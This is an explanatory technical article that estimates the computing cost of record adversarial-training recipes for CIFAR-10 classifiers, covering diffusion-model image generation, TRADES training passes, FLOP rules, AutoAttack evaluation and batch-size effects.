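# The computing cost and reproducibility of record adversarial training on diffusion-generated images

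## What is a generated-data robustness recipe, and which of its steps use the computing?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have known for more than a decade that they can make an accurate classifier fail by altering a picture so slightly that people hardly notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Much of the work on defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The highest robustness scores on CIFAR-10 have come from one compute-intensive recipe. Researchers generate millions of additional pictures with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and then train a very large classifier on the real and generated pictures together, attacking it with adversarial examples at every training step.

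### Measuring robustness

Attacks may alter a picture only within a set limit, because unlimited changes could turn a cat into a ship. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel stores its red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. Strictly, the classifier would have to be right for every permitted alteration, but nobody can check that exactly for networks of useful size. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020), researchers instead run attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower the count.

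The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit, then repeatedly works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, moves each value a fixed distance in that direction, and pulls back any value beyond the limit. PGD can fail to find errors that exist within the limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced these failures partly to the fixed distance and partly to the way PGD measures error. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient (the computed direction of change) rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. On one published model, they divided the classifier's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and the same attack then measured the model's weakness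 much more accurately.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in how they measure error. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration to an image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the classifier thousands of times. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

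RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, ranks models by their accuracy under that attack. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of copying the number from the paper. They exclude classifiers that answer at random, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem each time they answer, because these features mostly hinder attacks without making the classifier much more robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. A "record" in this literature means the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench, for a given dataset and attack limit, at the time of publication.

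### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands and then adjusts the network's weights so that it does better on the altered pictures. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where x is a picture, y its correct class, f_θ the network and δ any alteration within the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Most of the recipes here use a variant called TRADES, whose loss has two parts:

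CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

The first part is the ordinary classification error on the clean picture x. The second, weighted by β, is a penalty for any change in the model's prediction on the attacked picture x′.

Here is where most of the computing goes. The recipes use ten PGD steps per picture, and each step needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one. (A count of passes would suggest more than ten. The difference is presumably that an attack pass needs gradients for the picture but not for the weights, which spares part of the work.)

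The networks are also large. A residual network is a stack of layers grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to its output, which keeps very deep networks trainable. A wide residual network (WRN) has more channels in every layer. WRN-28-10, with 28 layers at ten times the standard width, has about 36 million weights. Most of the record attempts use WRN-70-16, which has about 267 million weights, or a similar network.

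Adversarial training on the 50,000 real photographs alone soon overfits, with accuracy under attack still rising on the training pictures but falling on the test pictures. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.57% at epoch 86 and fell to 44.89% by the end. With 20 million generated pictures added, the same network ended at 63.84% and showed no decline. The cause of the overfitting is still disputed, but a common view is that 50,000 pictures are too few for this kind of training, and a good generator supplies many more that resemble the originals without copying them.

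Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that real pictures from outside CIFAR-10 also eliminate the overfitting. They added 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners had already withdrawn because it contained offensive material. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set avoids this problem, and RobustBench does not count its output as extra data.

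### The recipe in order

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps. The record recipes first used DDPM (2020), which needs hundreds of steps per picture, and later EDM (2022), which needs about 20. EDM's pictures also have a lower FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones.

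Obtaining the diffusion model is a one-time step, and for CIFAR-10 it takes almost no computing because trained DDPM and EDM models are available online from their developers. For other datasets, someone has to train a model. Wang and colleagues trained their own EDM models for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (a set of house-number digits).

The next step is to sample the generated pool, a stored set of images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind note that new images could in principle be generated during training, but for efficiency they generated and stored theirs in advance. Everyone in this line of work does much the same. This step also has to be done only once, since any number of training runs can use the pool, and so can other groups if its makers release it, as Gowal and colleagues did.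 The GPU time it takes is proportional to the number of images.

Each generated picture then needs a label. The DDPM model used in 2021 generated pictures without a specified class, so Gowal and colleagues labelled them with an ordinary, non-robust classifier (95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set). This requires training one small network once and running one forward pass per picture. The EDM version that Wang and colleagues used takes the class as an input, which serves as the label, so it doesn't need this step.

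Some pools are also filtered, so a pool's size is a poor guide to the computing needed to generate it. For their pool of one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. They did not filter their larger pools. Going from one million to 50 million images therefore takes ten times as much sampling computation, rather than fifty.

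The remaining steps are repeated for every new model. The training program fills each batch with real and generated pictures in a fixed proportion. Wang and colleagues used 30% real pictures with the pool of one million generated pictures and 20% with larger pools. Mixing takes almost no computing. Adversarial training on the mixed batches, with its ten attack steps per picture, uses a lot, and it must be rerun from scratch whenever somebody changes the architecture, the loss or the attack limit.

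During training, the program also keeps a running average of the weights. After each update, the new average is 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the current weights. Researchers evaluate and publish the averaged network. Averaging noticeably raises robust accuracy and requires a second copy of the weights in memory and very little arithmetic.

Every run also uses some computation to choose a checkpoint, the saved state of the network that will count as the result. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training pictures, attacked them with 40-step PGD in every epoch, and kept the checkpoint that did best. This adds only about 41,000 attack steps per epoch to the 500,000 that training itself needs. The choice makes little difference once the pool is large. In their runs with 20 million generated pictures, the chosen checkpoint and the final one never differed by more than about 0.3 points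 under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues doubled the training computation by training two models for every setting and keeping whichever did better on the held-out pictures.

AutoAttack runs last, once on each finished model. With its standard settings, a picture that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 gradient-free queries. Testing a model with 70% robust accuracy takes roughly 13 million gradient steps and 35 million queries over the 10,000 test pictures. A training run of 2,000 epochs takes a billion attack steps, so the final test adds at most a few per cent to the run's computing. It is still slow enough that Wang and colleagues tracked their models' progress with PGD instead of running AutoAttack at every epoch.

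These costs are commonly measured in A100-hours or floating-point operations (FLOPs). An A100-hour is one Nvidia A100 graphics processor running for one hour, a convenient unit because Wang and colleagues trained on A100s. Bartoldson and colleagues count FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications a computation needs, whose number does not depend on the hardware.

### What an epoch means here

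Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 training pictures, whatever the size of the pool. An epoch usually means one pass through the whole training set, but with a pool of 50 million pictures that would be a thousand times longer than with CIFAR-10 alone, and epoch counts from papers with different pool sizes would not be comparable. If 30% of the pictures are real, an epoch contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones. Gowal and colleagues had used the same convention under the name "CIFAR-10-equivalent epochs". Their standard run of 400 such epochs takes about 19,000 weight updates on batches of 1,024 pictures.

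The computing needed for training depends on the number of epochs, and the computing needed for sampling depends on the number of images, so either can grow without the other. Replacing a pool of one million images with one of 50 million, while training the same network for the same number of epochs, takes more computing for sampling but the same amount for training. Wang and colleagues accordingly report that their gains require no "additional training time per epoch".

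The WRN-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with a pool of one million generated images, 800 with five million and 2,000 with 50 million. The strongest earlier WRN-70-16 in the same comparison that used no generated images had trained for 200. Training time increased with the size of the pool because a network that no longer overfits keeps improving as training continues. A run of 2,000 epochs processes 100 million images, ten times as many as a run of 200, so at ten attack steps per image it needs ten times the computation.

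The convention also lets us calculate how often a run uses each image. A run of 2,000 epochs with 20% real images draws 80 million times from the generated pool and 20 million times from the real photographs. With a pool of 50 million, it uses each generated image 1.6 times on average and each CIFAR-10 photograph about 400 times. Gowal and colleagues paired 2,000 epochs with a pool of 100 million, which was more than the run could use, because it processed only 100 million images in total, including any real ones.

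With rare exceptions, Bartoldson and colleagues generated just enough pictures for the network to see each one once. At that rate, 100 million pictures correspond to 2,000 traditional epochs, and the 300 million used for their best model correspond to 6,000. A longer run therefore needs more pictures, so the computing for sampling rises in step with the computing for training. The pictures still need to be generated only once, because the same stored pictures could be used for all eight sizes of network they trained, from 6 million to 316 million weights.

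## How much does it cost to generate tens of millions of training images?

Wang and colleagues trained their best network on a pool of 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images, which takes roughly 440 A100-hours to generate with EDM. The older DDPM would have needed several thousand GPU-hours for the same pool, though on slower GPUs. The total GPU time is the number of images multiplied by the number of diffusion network runs per image and the GPU time per run, so it grows in proportion to the number of images.

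### Steps and network passes

In one forward pass, the network inside a diffusion model takes a noisy picture and estimates what the clean picture looks like. A procedure called the sampler uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise, then runs the network again on the result.

DDPM's sampler runs the network once per step. It originally used 1,000 steps, and later refinements cut that to a few hundred. Going much lower fails because each step moves in a fixed direction, while the path from noise to image curves.

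EDM corrects for the bend with Heun's method, a standard technique for solving differential equations. The sampler takes a trial step, runs the network again at the new point, averages the two directions, and then takes the real step from where it started. Each step takes two passes except the last, which ends at zero noise and gets no correction. N steps need 2N − 1 passes, so the 20 steps that Wang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 need 39. A 250-step DDPM run needs more than six times as many passes.

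Wang and colleagues' published timings fit this formula closely. They generated five million images at eight settings between 5 and 40 steps, and every additional five steps (ten passes) added 2.75 to 2.80 hours.

They also compared samplers at nearly the same running time, using one older diffusion network to generate five million images with each. A plain sampler that makes one pass per step took 3.75 hours and gave an FID of 10.06. Heun's method makes about two passes per step but used half as many steps, so it took 3.62 hours, and it improved the FID to 4.03. Adding EDM's schedule for removing the noise improved the FID to 2.98 with the same number of passes and the same running time. Classifiers trained on images from the three samplers reached 60.53%, 61.29% and 61.46% robust accuracy, respectively.

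### Measured times

Wang and colleagues generated five million images at 20 steps in 10.92 hours on four A100s. That is 8.7 A100-hours per million images, or about 32 images per second on each card. At that rate, fifty million images take 437 A100-hours, or four and a half days on the same four cards.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports sampling one million CIFAR-10 images from DDPM, with 250 steps, in 23.8 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018. That is 95 card-hours per million images, eleven times the EDM figure.

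The elevenfold gap overstates the gain from the better sampler because the hardware also differs. Each 2080 Ti got through about 730 image-passes per second, and each A100 about 1,240. Roughly a factor of 6.4 therefore comes from EDM needing fewer passes, and the remaining 1.7 comes from the faster card and any difference between the two diffusion networks. By the same reasoning, a group running EDM on 2080 Ti cards would need about 15 card-hours per million images.

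Gowal and colleagues generated 100 million DDPM images in 2021. They report how long their classifiers took to train but give no time or hardware for the sampling. At the rate Sehwag and colleagues measured, 100 million images would take about 9,500 hours on a 2080 Ti, or 99 days on a machine with four of them. If Gowal and colleagues ran the full 1,000 steps, it would take four times as long. DeepMind probably had faster hardware, so these figures are a better guide to the amount of computation than to what DeepMind spent. EDM would generate the same number of images in about 870 A100-hours.

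The EDM timings vary widely. The sampler comparison took 3.62 hours for five million images at 20 steps, but the main timings for the same number of images and steps are close to 11 hours. The comparison used a different trained network, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. The network, the batch size or the number of GPUs could each account for it. If a network as good as EDM's can match the 3.62 hours on four A100s, generating 50 million images would take about 145 A100-hours. The safer estimate is 437 A100-hours, because it comes from the model that made the published pools.

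Sampling is easy to split across many cards because each image is generated independently. With 64 cards, generating 50 million images takes about seven hours, and the cards don't need to communicate or be the same type. Sampling computes no gradients, which keeps memory use low, and an interrupted job loses only the batch in progress.

### Fewer steps, worse images

The obvious way to reduce computation is to use fewer sampling steps. Wang and colleagues tested how the number of steps affects robustness by generating a pool of images at each setting and training a WRN-28-10 on it for 400 epochs. The table gives their FID and AutoAttack results, along with the passes and A100-hours calculated from the formula and timings above.

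| Steps | Passes per image | A100-hours per million images | A100-hours for 50 million | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 2.1 | 104 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 19 | 4.3 | 215 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 15 | 29 | 6.5 | 325 | 1.85 | 63.24% |
| 20 | 39 | 8.7 | 437 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 79 | 17.6 | 881 | 1.88 | 63.03% |

Cutting the number of steps from 20 to 10 halves the computing cost and lowers robust accuracy by about half a point. Cutting it to 5 halves the cost again and lowers robust accuracy by another five points. Beyond 20 steps both measures get slightly worse, so there is no reason to use more.

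Fifteen steps look like the better bargain. When Wang and colleagues trained the same network five times on one million images, robust accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The gap between 15 and 20 steps is 0.11 points, so it could easily be chance, and the shorter run saves a quarter of the computing. (The 5-step row needs some caution. It shows higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under ordinary PGD, 57.78% against 57.33%, and the stronger attack should normally give the lower number.)

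Wang and colleagues had filtered these pools, which probably removed some of the images spoiled by using few sampling steps. An unfiltered pool of 50 million images generated at 10 steps might therefore lose more than half a point.

For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Wang and colleagues used 25 steps because that setting had the lowest FID. On CIFAR-100, the FID was 2.090 with 25 steps and 2.103 with 20, a difference that is unlikely to matter. If their CIFAR-100 model runs as fast as the CIFAR-10 one, the five extra steps added about 110 A100-hours to generating the 50 million images.

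Bartoldson and colleagues deliberately generated some low-quality images to measure how image quality affects robustness. They ran EDM at 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 steps, and the FID improved from 35.54 at 5 steps to 14.26 at 6 and 6.79 at 7. They also used two newer generators, PFGM++ at 18 steps and Discriminator Guidance at 20, which reached 1.76 and 1.65. They made 100 million images with each of four of these seven configurations and 30 million with each of the other three. If the two newer generators took as long per pass as EDM, all seven pools would have taken about 3,100 A100-hours. The 300 million images behind their best model would take about 2,600 A100-hours at the 20-step rate. Their scaling laws address how large a pool is worth generating for a given training budget.

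### Images generated and thrown away

Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept one million, which took about 44 A100-hours instead of the 9 needed to generate one million without filtering. Scoring the images adds very little time, since the classifier runs once per image while the diffusion network runs 39 times.

It isn't clear that the filter was worthwhile. Wang and colleagues also trained on all five million images, unfiltered, with the same network, batch size and number of epochs. Robust accuracy was 64.05%, against 63.35% for the filtered million. Once a group has generated five million images, discarding four million saves only disk space. A one-million pool does make it easier to compare results with earlier work, much of which used pools of that size.

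Sehwag and colleagues filtered differently. They trained a classifier to tell generated images from real ones under attack, then kept the 10 million of their 15 million DDPM images that were hardest for it to distinguish from real ones. Compared with 10 million images chosen at random, this selection added an average of 0.5 points of robust accuracy under one kind of attack limit and 0.2 under another. Generating the five million discarded images takes about 480 card-hours at their measured rate, and the group could also have kept all 15 million.

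EDM takes about 1% longer to generate images when the class is specified, and robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the class-specific images. Models that can't take the class as input have to generate slightly more images than are needed. Gowal and colleagues wanted 100,000 DDPM images of each class, so they had to keep sampling until every class had that many.

### Larger images

The figures so far are for 32 by 32 pixel images. Sehwag and colleagues also generated 64 by 64 images with a DDPM trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Generating 100,000 of them took 26.1 hours on the same four cards. Each image had four times as many pixels but took eleven times as long, presumably because the diffusion network for ImageNet is also larger. They used 400,000 of these images, which took about 420 card-hours to generate, and robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 28.1%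 to 28.4%.

Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to ImageNet training and gained 0.86 points with a large network and almost nothing with a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, they had gained more than six points with one million generated images. Larger images take much more computing to generate, and in both ImageNet experiments the gain was much smaller.

### Storing and loading the pool

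An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes, because it has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values each. One million images fill about 3 GB, 50 million fill 154 GB, and 300 million fill 922 GB. Labels add one byte per image. At ImageNet's usual resolution of 256 × 256, five million uncompressed images fill almost a terabyte.

Disk space is cheap, but memory can be a problem. The simplest training program loads the whole pool into main memory. Any computer can do this with one million images, but 50 million require a large server. If a program starts a separate process for each GPU, each process may load its own copy, and eight copies of a 154 GB pool take 1.2 TB.

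Reading images from disk as training needs them avoids this, and it is easy because adversarial training is slow. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 takes about three and a half minutes per epoch on four A100s. In that time the program reads 50,000 images, or 154 MB, at less than 1 MB per second. If it picks generated images at random, it makes about 190 small reads per second. A solid-state drive can easily handle that, but an old spinning disk might not. A program can also shuffle the pool once and then read it in order, because the original order of independent samples doesn't matter.

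### Using somebody else's pool

A group can avoid this computation by downloading an existing pool of images. The 154 GB pool takes about twenty minutes to download on a one-gigabit connection, while generating it takes 437 A100-hours. Sehwag and colleagues downloaded six million of their 15 million DDPM images from a set that other researchers had already released, which saved them about 570 card-hours, or six days on their machine. They promised to publish their own images too.

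Gowal and colleagues put their generated datasets online with their models in 2021 so that other researchers could stop using the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Wang and colleagues have published their code, as have Bartoldson and colleagues. Trained EDM models for CIFAR-10 are also public, so a group without access to an existing pool of images can make an equivalent one for the price in the table. The images will differ from the originals, but with tens of millions of samples from the same model, the difference should hardly affect the result.

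### Cheaper generators

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have existed for years, need only one pass per image. More recently, researchers have trained relatives of diffusion models to produce an image in one or two passes. At EDM's speed per pass, 50 million one-pass images would take about 11 A100-hours, so in principle sampling could require almost no compute.

In two studies, however, GAN images were less useful for adversarial training than images from the diffusion model DDPM. Gowal and colleagues generated one million images with each of several models and trained the same network on each set. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but the network reached 58.17% robust accuracy with StyleGAN2 images and 60.73% with DDPM images. Sehwag and colleagues found a larger gap. Their network reached 53.1% robust accuracy without generated images, 52.5% with StyleGAN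 images and 60.6% with DDPM images.

A low FID does not guarantee that a fast generator's images will be useful for adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues propose a better test, in which they train classifiers to separate generated from real images while an attacker alters both, and measure how quickly the classifiers fail as the permitted alteration grows. With DDPM images they fail almost at once, which means that the generated images lie very close to real ones. The test ranked seven generators in exactly the order of the robust accuracy they produced, while FID was off by 1.7 places on average. Only one of the seven was a diffusion model, though, so the test has not been shown to separate two good diffusion samplers. A surer way to compare samplers is to generate a million images with the new one, which takes minutes at one pass per image, and train a small network on them before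 generating the rest.

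## How much does it cost to train a large network adversarially on them?

Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs, took about 2,650 A100-hours, going by the time per epoch they report. That is two weeks on eight A100s, and six times the computing needed to generate its pool of 50 million images. About three-quarters of the training computation goes into attacking the images, and the rest into learning from them.

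### Why one training step costs 27 forward passes

A forward pass runs an image through the network to get a score for each class. A backward pass then works back through the layers to find what would change the error. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation used in training by the number of forward passes.

In ordinary training, each image takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it does two calculations at every layer, each roughly the size of the forward calculation. It calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the pass can continue to the previous layer, and how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that training can adjust them. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

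A TRADES step with ten attack steps costs 27:

| Part of the step | What it runs | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the clean image | 1 forward | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 10 forward, 10 backward to the image only | 20 |
| Predictions for the loss | 2 forward (clean and attacked) | 2 |
| Weight update | backward through both predictions | 4 |
| Total | | 27 |

The attack needs the clean prediction because TRADES searches for the alteration that moves the network's output furthest from that prediction. Each attack step changes only the image, so its backward pass can skip the weight gradients and takes as much computation as one forward pass instead of two. The final backward pass needs the weight gradients for both the clean and the attacked image, so it takes as much as four. Bartoldson and colleagues got the same total of 27 by running PyTorch's operation counter on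 their training loop.

With K attack steps, the same reasoning gives 2K + 7 forward passes. Five steps would therefore take 17 passes, 63% of the 27 needed for ten steps, because seven of the passes don't depend on K. Computing the clean prediction once and using it for both the attack and the loss would save one pass, less than 4% of the ten-step total.

A program can need much more computation if it needlessly computes the weight gradients in every attack step. Each step then takes as much computation as three forward passes, and the total rises to 37. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, estimated every backward pass at two forward passes, including those in the attack. Their totals for a training run should therefore be roughly a third higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' for the same run.

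### From passes to FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues turn the pass count into a simple rule:

training FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of images processed. An image that the run uses twice counts twice. The rule was never more than 1% off in over 9,000 measurements, which covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

The corresponding rule for training language models has a constant of 6, which comes from three passes at two operations per weight (one multiplication and one addition). The constant here is 1,300 times as large. The attack accounts for a factor of nine, and the rest comes from convolution, which applies the same weights at many positions in the image.

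A wide residual network has three stages, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, which quadruples the number of weights, while the number of positions falls to a quarter. Each stage therefore does about the same amount of arithmetic, and a forward pass uses each weight about 146 times on average. At two operations per use, that makes 293 operations per weight. Multiplying by 27 passes gives about 7,900, within about 1% of the measured constant.

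The rule's constant fits networks from 6 million to 316 million weights because depth and width drop out of the calculation. A different image size, architecture or number of attack steps would change the constant. For example, the same network would need four times as many operations on 64 by 64 images as on 32 by 32 images.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured forward passes with another tool, the DeepSpeed profiler, which provides an independent check on the rule. They report 77.6 billion operations per forward pass for a WRN-70-16 with 266 million weights. Multiplying by 27 gives 2.10 trillion operations per training image, compared with 2.08 trillion from the rule. For WRN-28-10 they report 10.5 billion per pass, or 284 billion per training image, which also matches the rule to within about 1%.

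Training a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs (100 million images) takes about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training a WRN-28-10 for 1,600 epochs takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁹, about a ninth as much.

### How long the training takes

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 on eight A100s at an average of 9.93 minutes per epoch, so 2,000 epochs take 331 hours, or about 2,650 A100-hours. They trained WRN-28-10 on four A100s at 3.45 minutes per epoch, so 1,600 epochs take 92 hours, or 368 A100-hours.

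Dividing the FLOPs by these times gives a speed per card of about 22 trillion operations per second on the large network and 17 trillion on the small one. An A100's rated maximum is 19.5 trillion at full 32-bit precision and 156 trillion in the reduced-precision format that PyTorch normally uses for convolutions on this card. The large network exceeded the full-precision maximum, so at least part of the work must have used reduced precision. Its speed was still only about a seventh of the reduced-precision maximum, so a training time calculated from that maximum would be about seven times too short.

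Older cards are slower still. Debenedetti and colleagues needed more than 16 days on a machine with four V100s, the generation before the A100, to train their largest network for 400 epochs. (They call it "WideResNet-76-10", which is not among the sizes they list, so they probably mean WRN-70-16.) The run took at least 3.8 V100-hours per epoch, compared with 1.3 A100-hours for Wang and colleagues. Training for 2,000 epochs on the same machine would take at least 80 days.

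*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) gives training times for networks trained with TRADES on Wang and colleagues' published images: about 7 hours for WRN-28-4, 7 days for WRN-28-10 and 20 days for WRN-82-12. These times show how long a group should expect to spend in 2026 training one large network on the equipment it has. They don't show how training time grows with network size, because the networks were trained on different hardware. WRN-28-10 took 24 times as long as WRN-28-4, although it has only about six times as many weights.

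In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in about two hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip built for neural networks. That is 64 core-hours, compared with 92 A100-hours for 400 epochs at Wang and colleagues' speed. DeepMind used plain adversarial training, which needs 23 forward passes per image instead of the 27 in Wang and colleagues' method. After allowing for that, the two groups used similar amounts of computing per epoch, and DeepMind finished sooner because it ran 32 cores at once.

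### Why the runs are so long

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a pool of 20 million images and a batch size of 2,048 for six different numbers of epochs. The A100-hours in the table are calculated from their time per epoch, and both accuracies are for the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images.

| Epochs | A100-hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92 | 91.27% | 63.69% |
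| 800 | 184 | 92.08% | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | 276 | 92.43% | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | 368 | 92.51% | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | 460 | 92.41% | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | 552 | 92.58% | 67.31% |

Each row uses 92 more A100-hours than the one before. The first increase raises robust accuracy by 2.0 points, and the next two raise it by 0.65 and 0.83. After 1,600 epochs, the gains are 0.08 and 0.09 points, each less than the 0.12-point standard deviation between repeated runs. The last 184 A100-hours therefore produced almost no measurable improvement for this network.

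Training for more epochs improved robust accuracy more than enlarging the pool of images did. At 400 epochs with a batch of 512, increasing the pool from one million images to 50 million raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.53%. With the pool fixed at 20 million, increasing the epochs from 400 to 1,600 raised it by 3.5 points. At 1,600 epochs, a pool of 50 million gave 67.17%, almost the same as the 67.14% from 20 million.

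The usual explanation is that a larger and more varied training set takes longer to learn. With 20 million generated images, a run of 400 epochs draws only 16 million times from the pool, so it ends before it could use every image once. Wang and colleagues call the result underfitting, meaning the network has not finished learning from the training images.

Each of the six training lengths in the table needed its own run, because the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, is scheduled to fall almost to zero by the end of the planned length. A run planned for 2,400 epochs is still making large changes to its weights at epoch 1,200, so stopping it there gives a worse network than a run planned for 1,200. The runs took about 1,930 A100-hours in total, all on the small network.

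There is no comparable test for WRN-70-16, because Wang and colleagues enlarged its pool of generated images whenever they trained it for longer. Larger networks can usually make use of more training, so 2,000 epochs may be worthwhile for WRN-70-16 even though WRN-28-10 gains little after 1,600. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws address how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and a longer run.

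### Do large batches make the network more robust?

The batch size is the number of images the program processes before it updates the weights. It doesn't change the amount of arithmetic in an epoch, because every image still needs 27 passes.

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with five million generated images at five batch sizes. Robust accuracy rose with batch size, from 63.90% at 128 to 64.72% at 256, 65.21% at 512, 65.29% at 1,024 and 65.50% at 2,048. The 1.6-point gain seems to require only more memory.

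Some of that gain may come from the learning rate, however, because all five runs started at 0.2. People who change the batch size usually change the learning rate in proportion, since larger batches make fewer updates per epoch (24 with 2,048 images, compared with about 390 with 128). *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this rule on two architectures without extra data. A rate of 0.1 worked well for a batch of 128, and scaling it in proportion helped at other batch sizes.

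By that rule, a rate of 0.2 suits a batch of 256. The run with batches of 128 images therefore had twice the recommended rate, and the run with batches of 2,048 had an eighth of it. Half of the total gain, 0.8 points, appears between 128 and 256, where the rate goes from too high to about right, so that half could easily be an effect of the learning rate. Wang and colleagues say that some intermediate batch size might be best if the rate were scaled.

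The large batches might also have done better with a different learning rate. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for good settings before their main runs and chose a rate of 0.3 with a batch of 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images. For larger datasets they chose a batch of 2,048, with a rate of 0.2 up to 200 million images and 0.1 at 300 million. Large batches still did well after tuning, but the best rate fell as the runs grew longer, which the proportional rule doesn't predict.

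There is also a theoretical argument for small batches. *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) predicts that robust accuracy on new images improves as the learning rate rises relative to the batch size. ("Diffusion" here means the random wandering of the weights during training, not image generation.) The paper recommends raising the learning rate rather than shrinking the batch, because smaller batches would make adversarial training, which is already slow, even slower. Wang and colleagues' batch of 128 did worst, although it had the highest learning rate relative to its size and so should have done best on this theory. A likely reason is that random wandering helps against overfitting, and a network trained on millions of generated images hardly overfits.

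ImageNet results suggest that intermediate batch sizes work best. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024 or 2,048 raised robust accuracy by about one point, while batches of 512 and 8,192 did slightly worse than 4,096.

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues' results conflict. In the batch-size comparison, a batch of 512 with five million images and 400 epochs gave 65.21%. Elsewhere in the paper, the same settings gave 64.05% or 64.25%, depending on the share of real images. Wang and colleagues do not explain this difference of about one point, which is more than half the effect the comparison is supposed to show. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, the smaller batch did better: a batch of 512 gave 64.27% and a batch of 2,048 gave 63.69%. Those two runs also differed in their share of real images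 (30% and 20%), but other results suggest this matters little.

The evidence that large batches improve robustness by themselves is therefore weak, at least beyond 512 images, but they are still useful because they let more chips work at the same time. In DeepMind's 2020 runs, a batch of 128 spread over 32 cores gave each core only four images, and 200 epochs took an hour and a half. A batch of 1,024 gave each core 32 images, and 400 epochs took two hours, so the larger batch got through the images about 1.5 times as fast on the same hardware.

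### Memory and the number of GPUs

A GPU has to store each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them, so the memory a run needs grows with the number of images on each card. WRN-70-16 needs roughly 120 MB per image, estimated from its 66 convolutional layers with three stored arrays each. The weight update processes the clean image and the attacked one together, which doubles this to about 240 MB. Adding attack steps does not increase the memory needed, because the program discards each step's results before starting the next.

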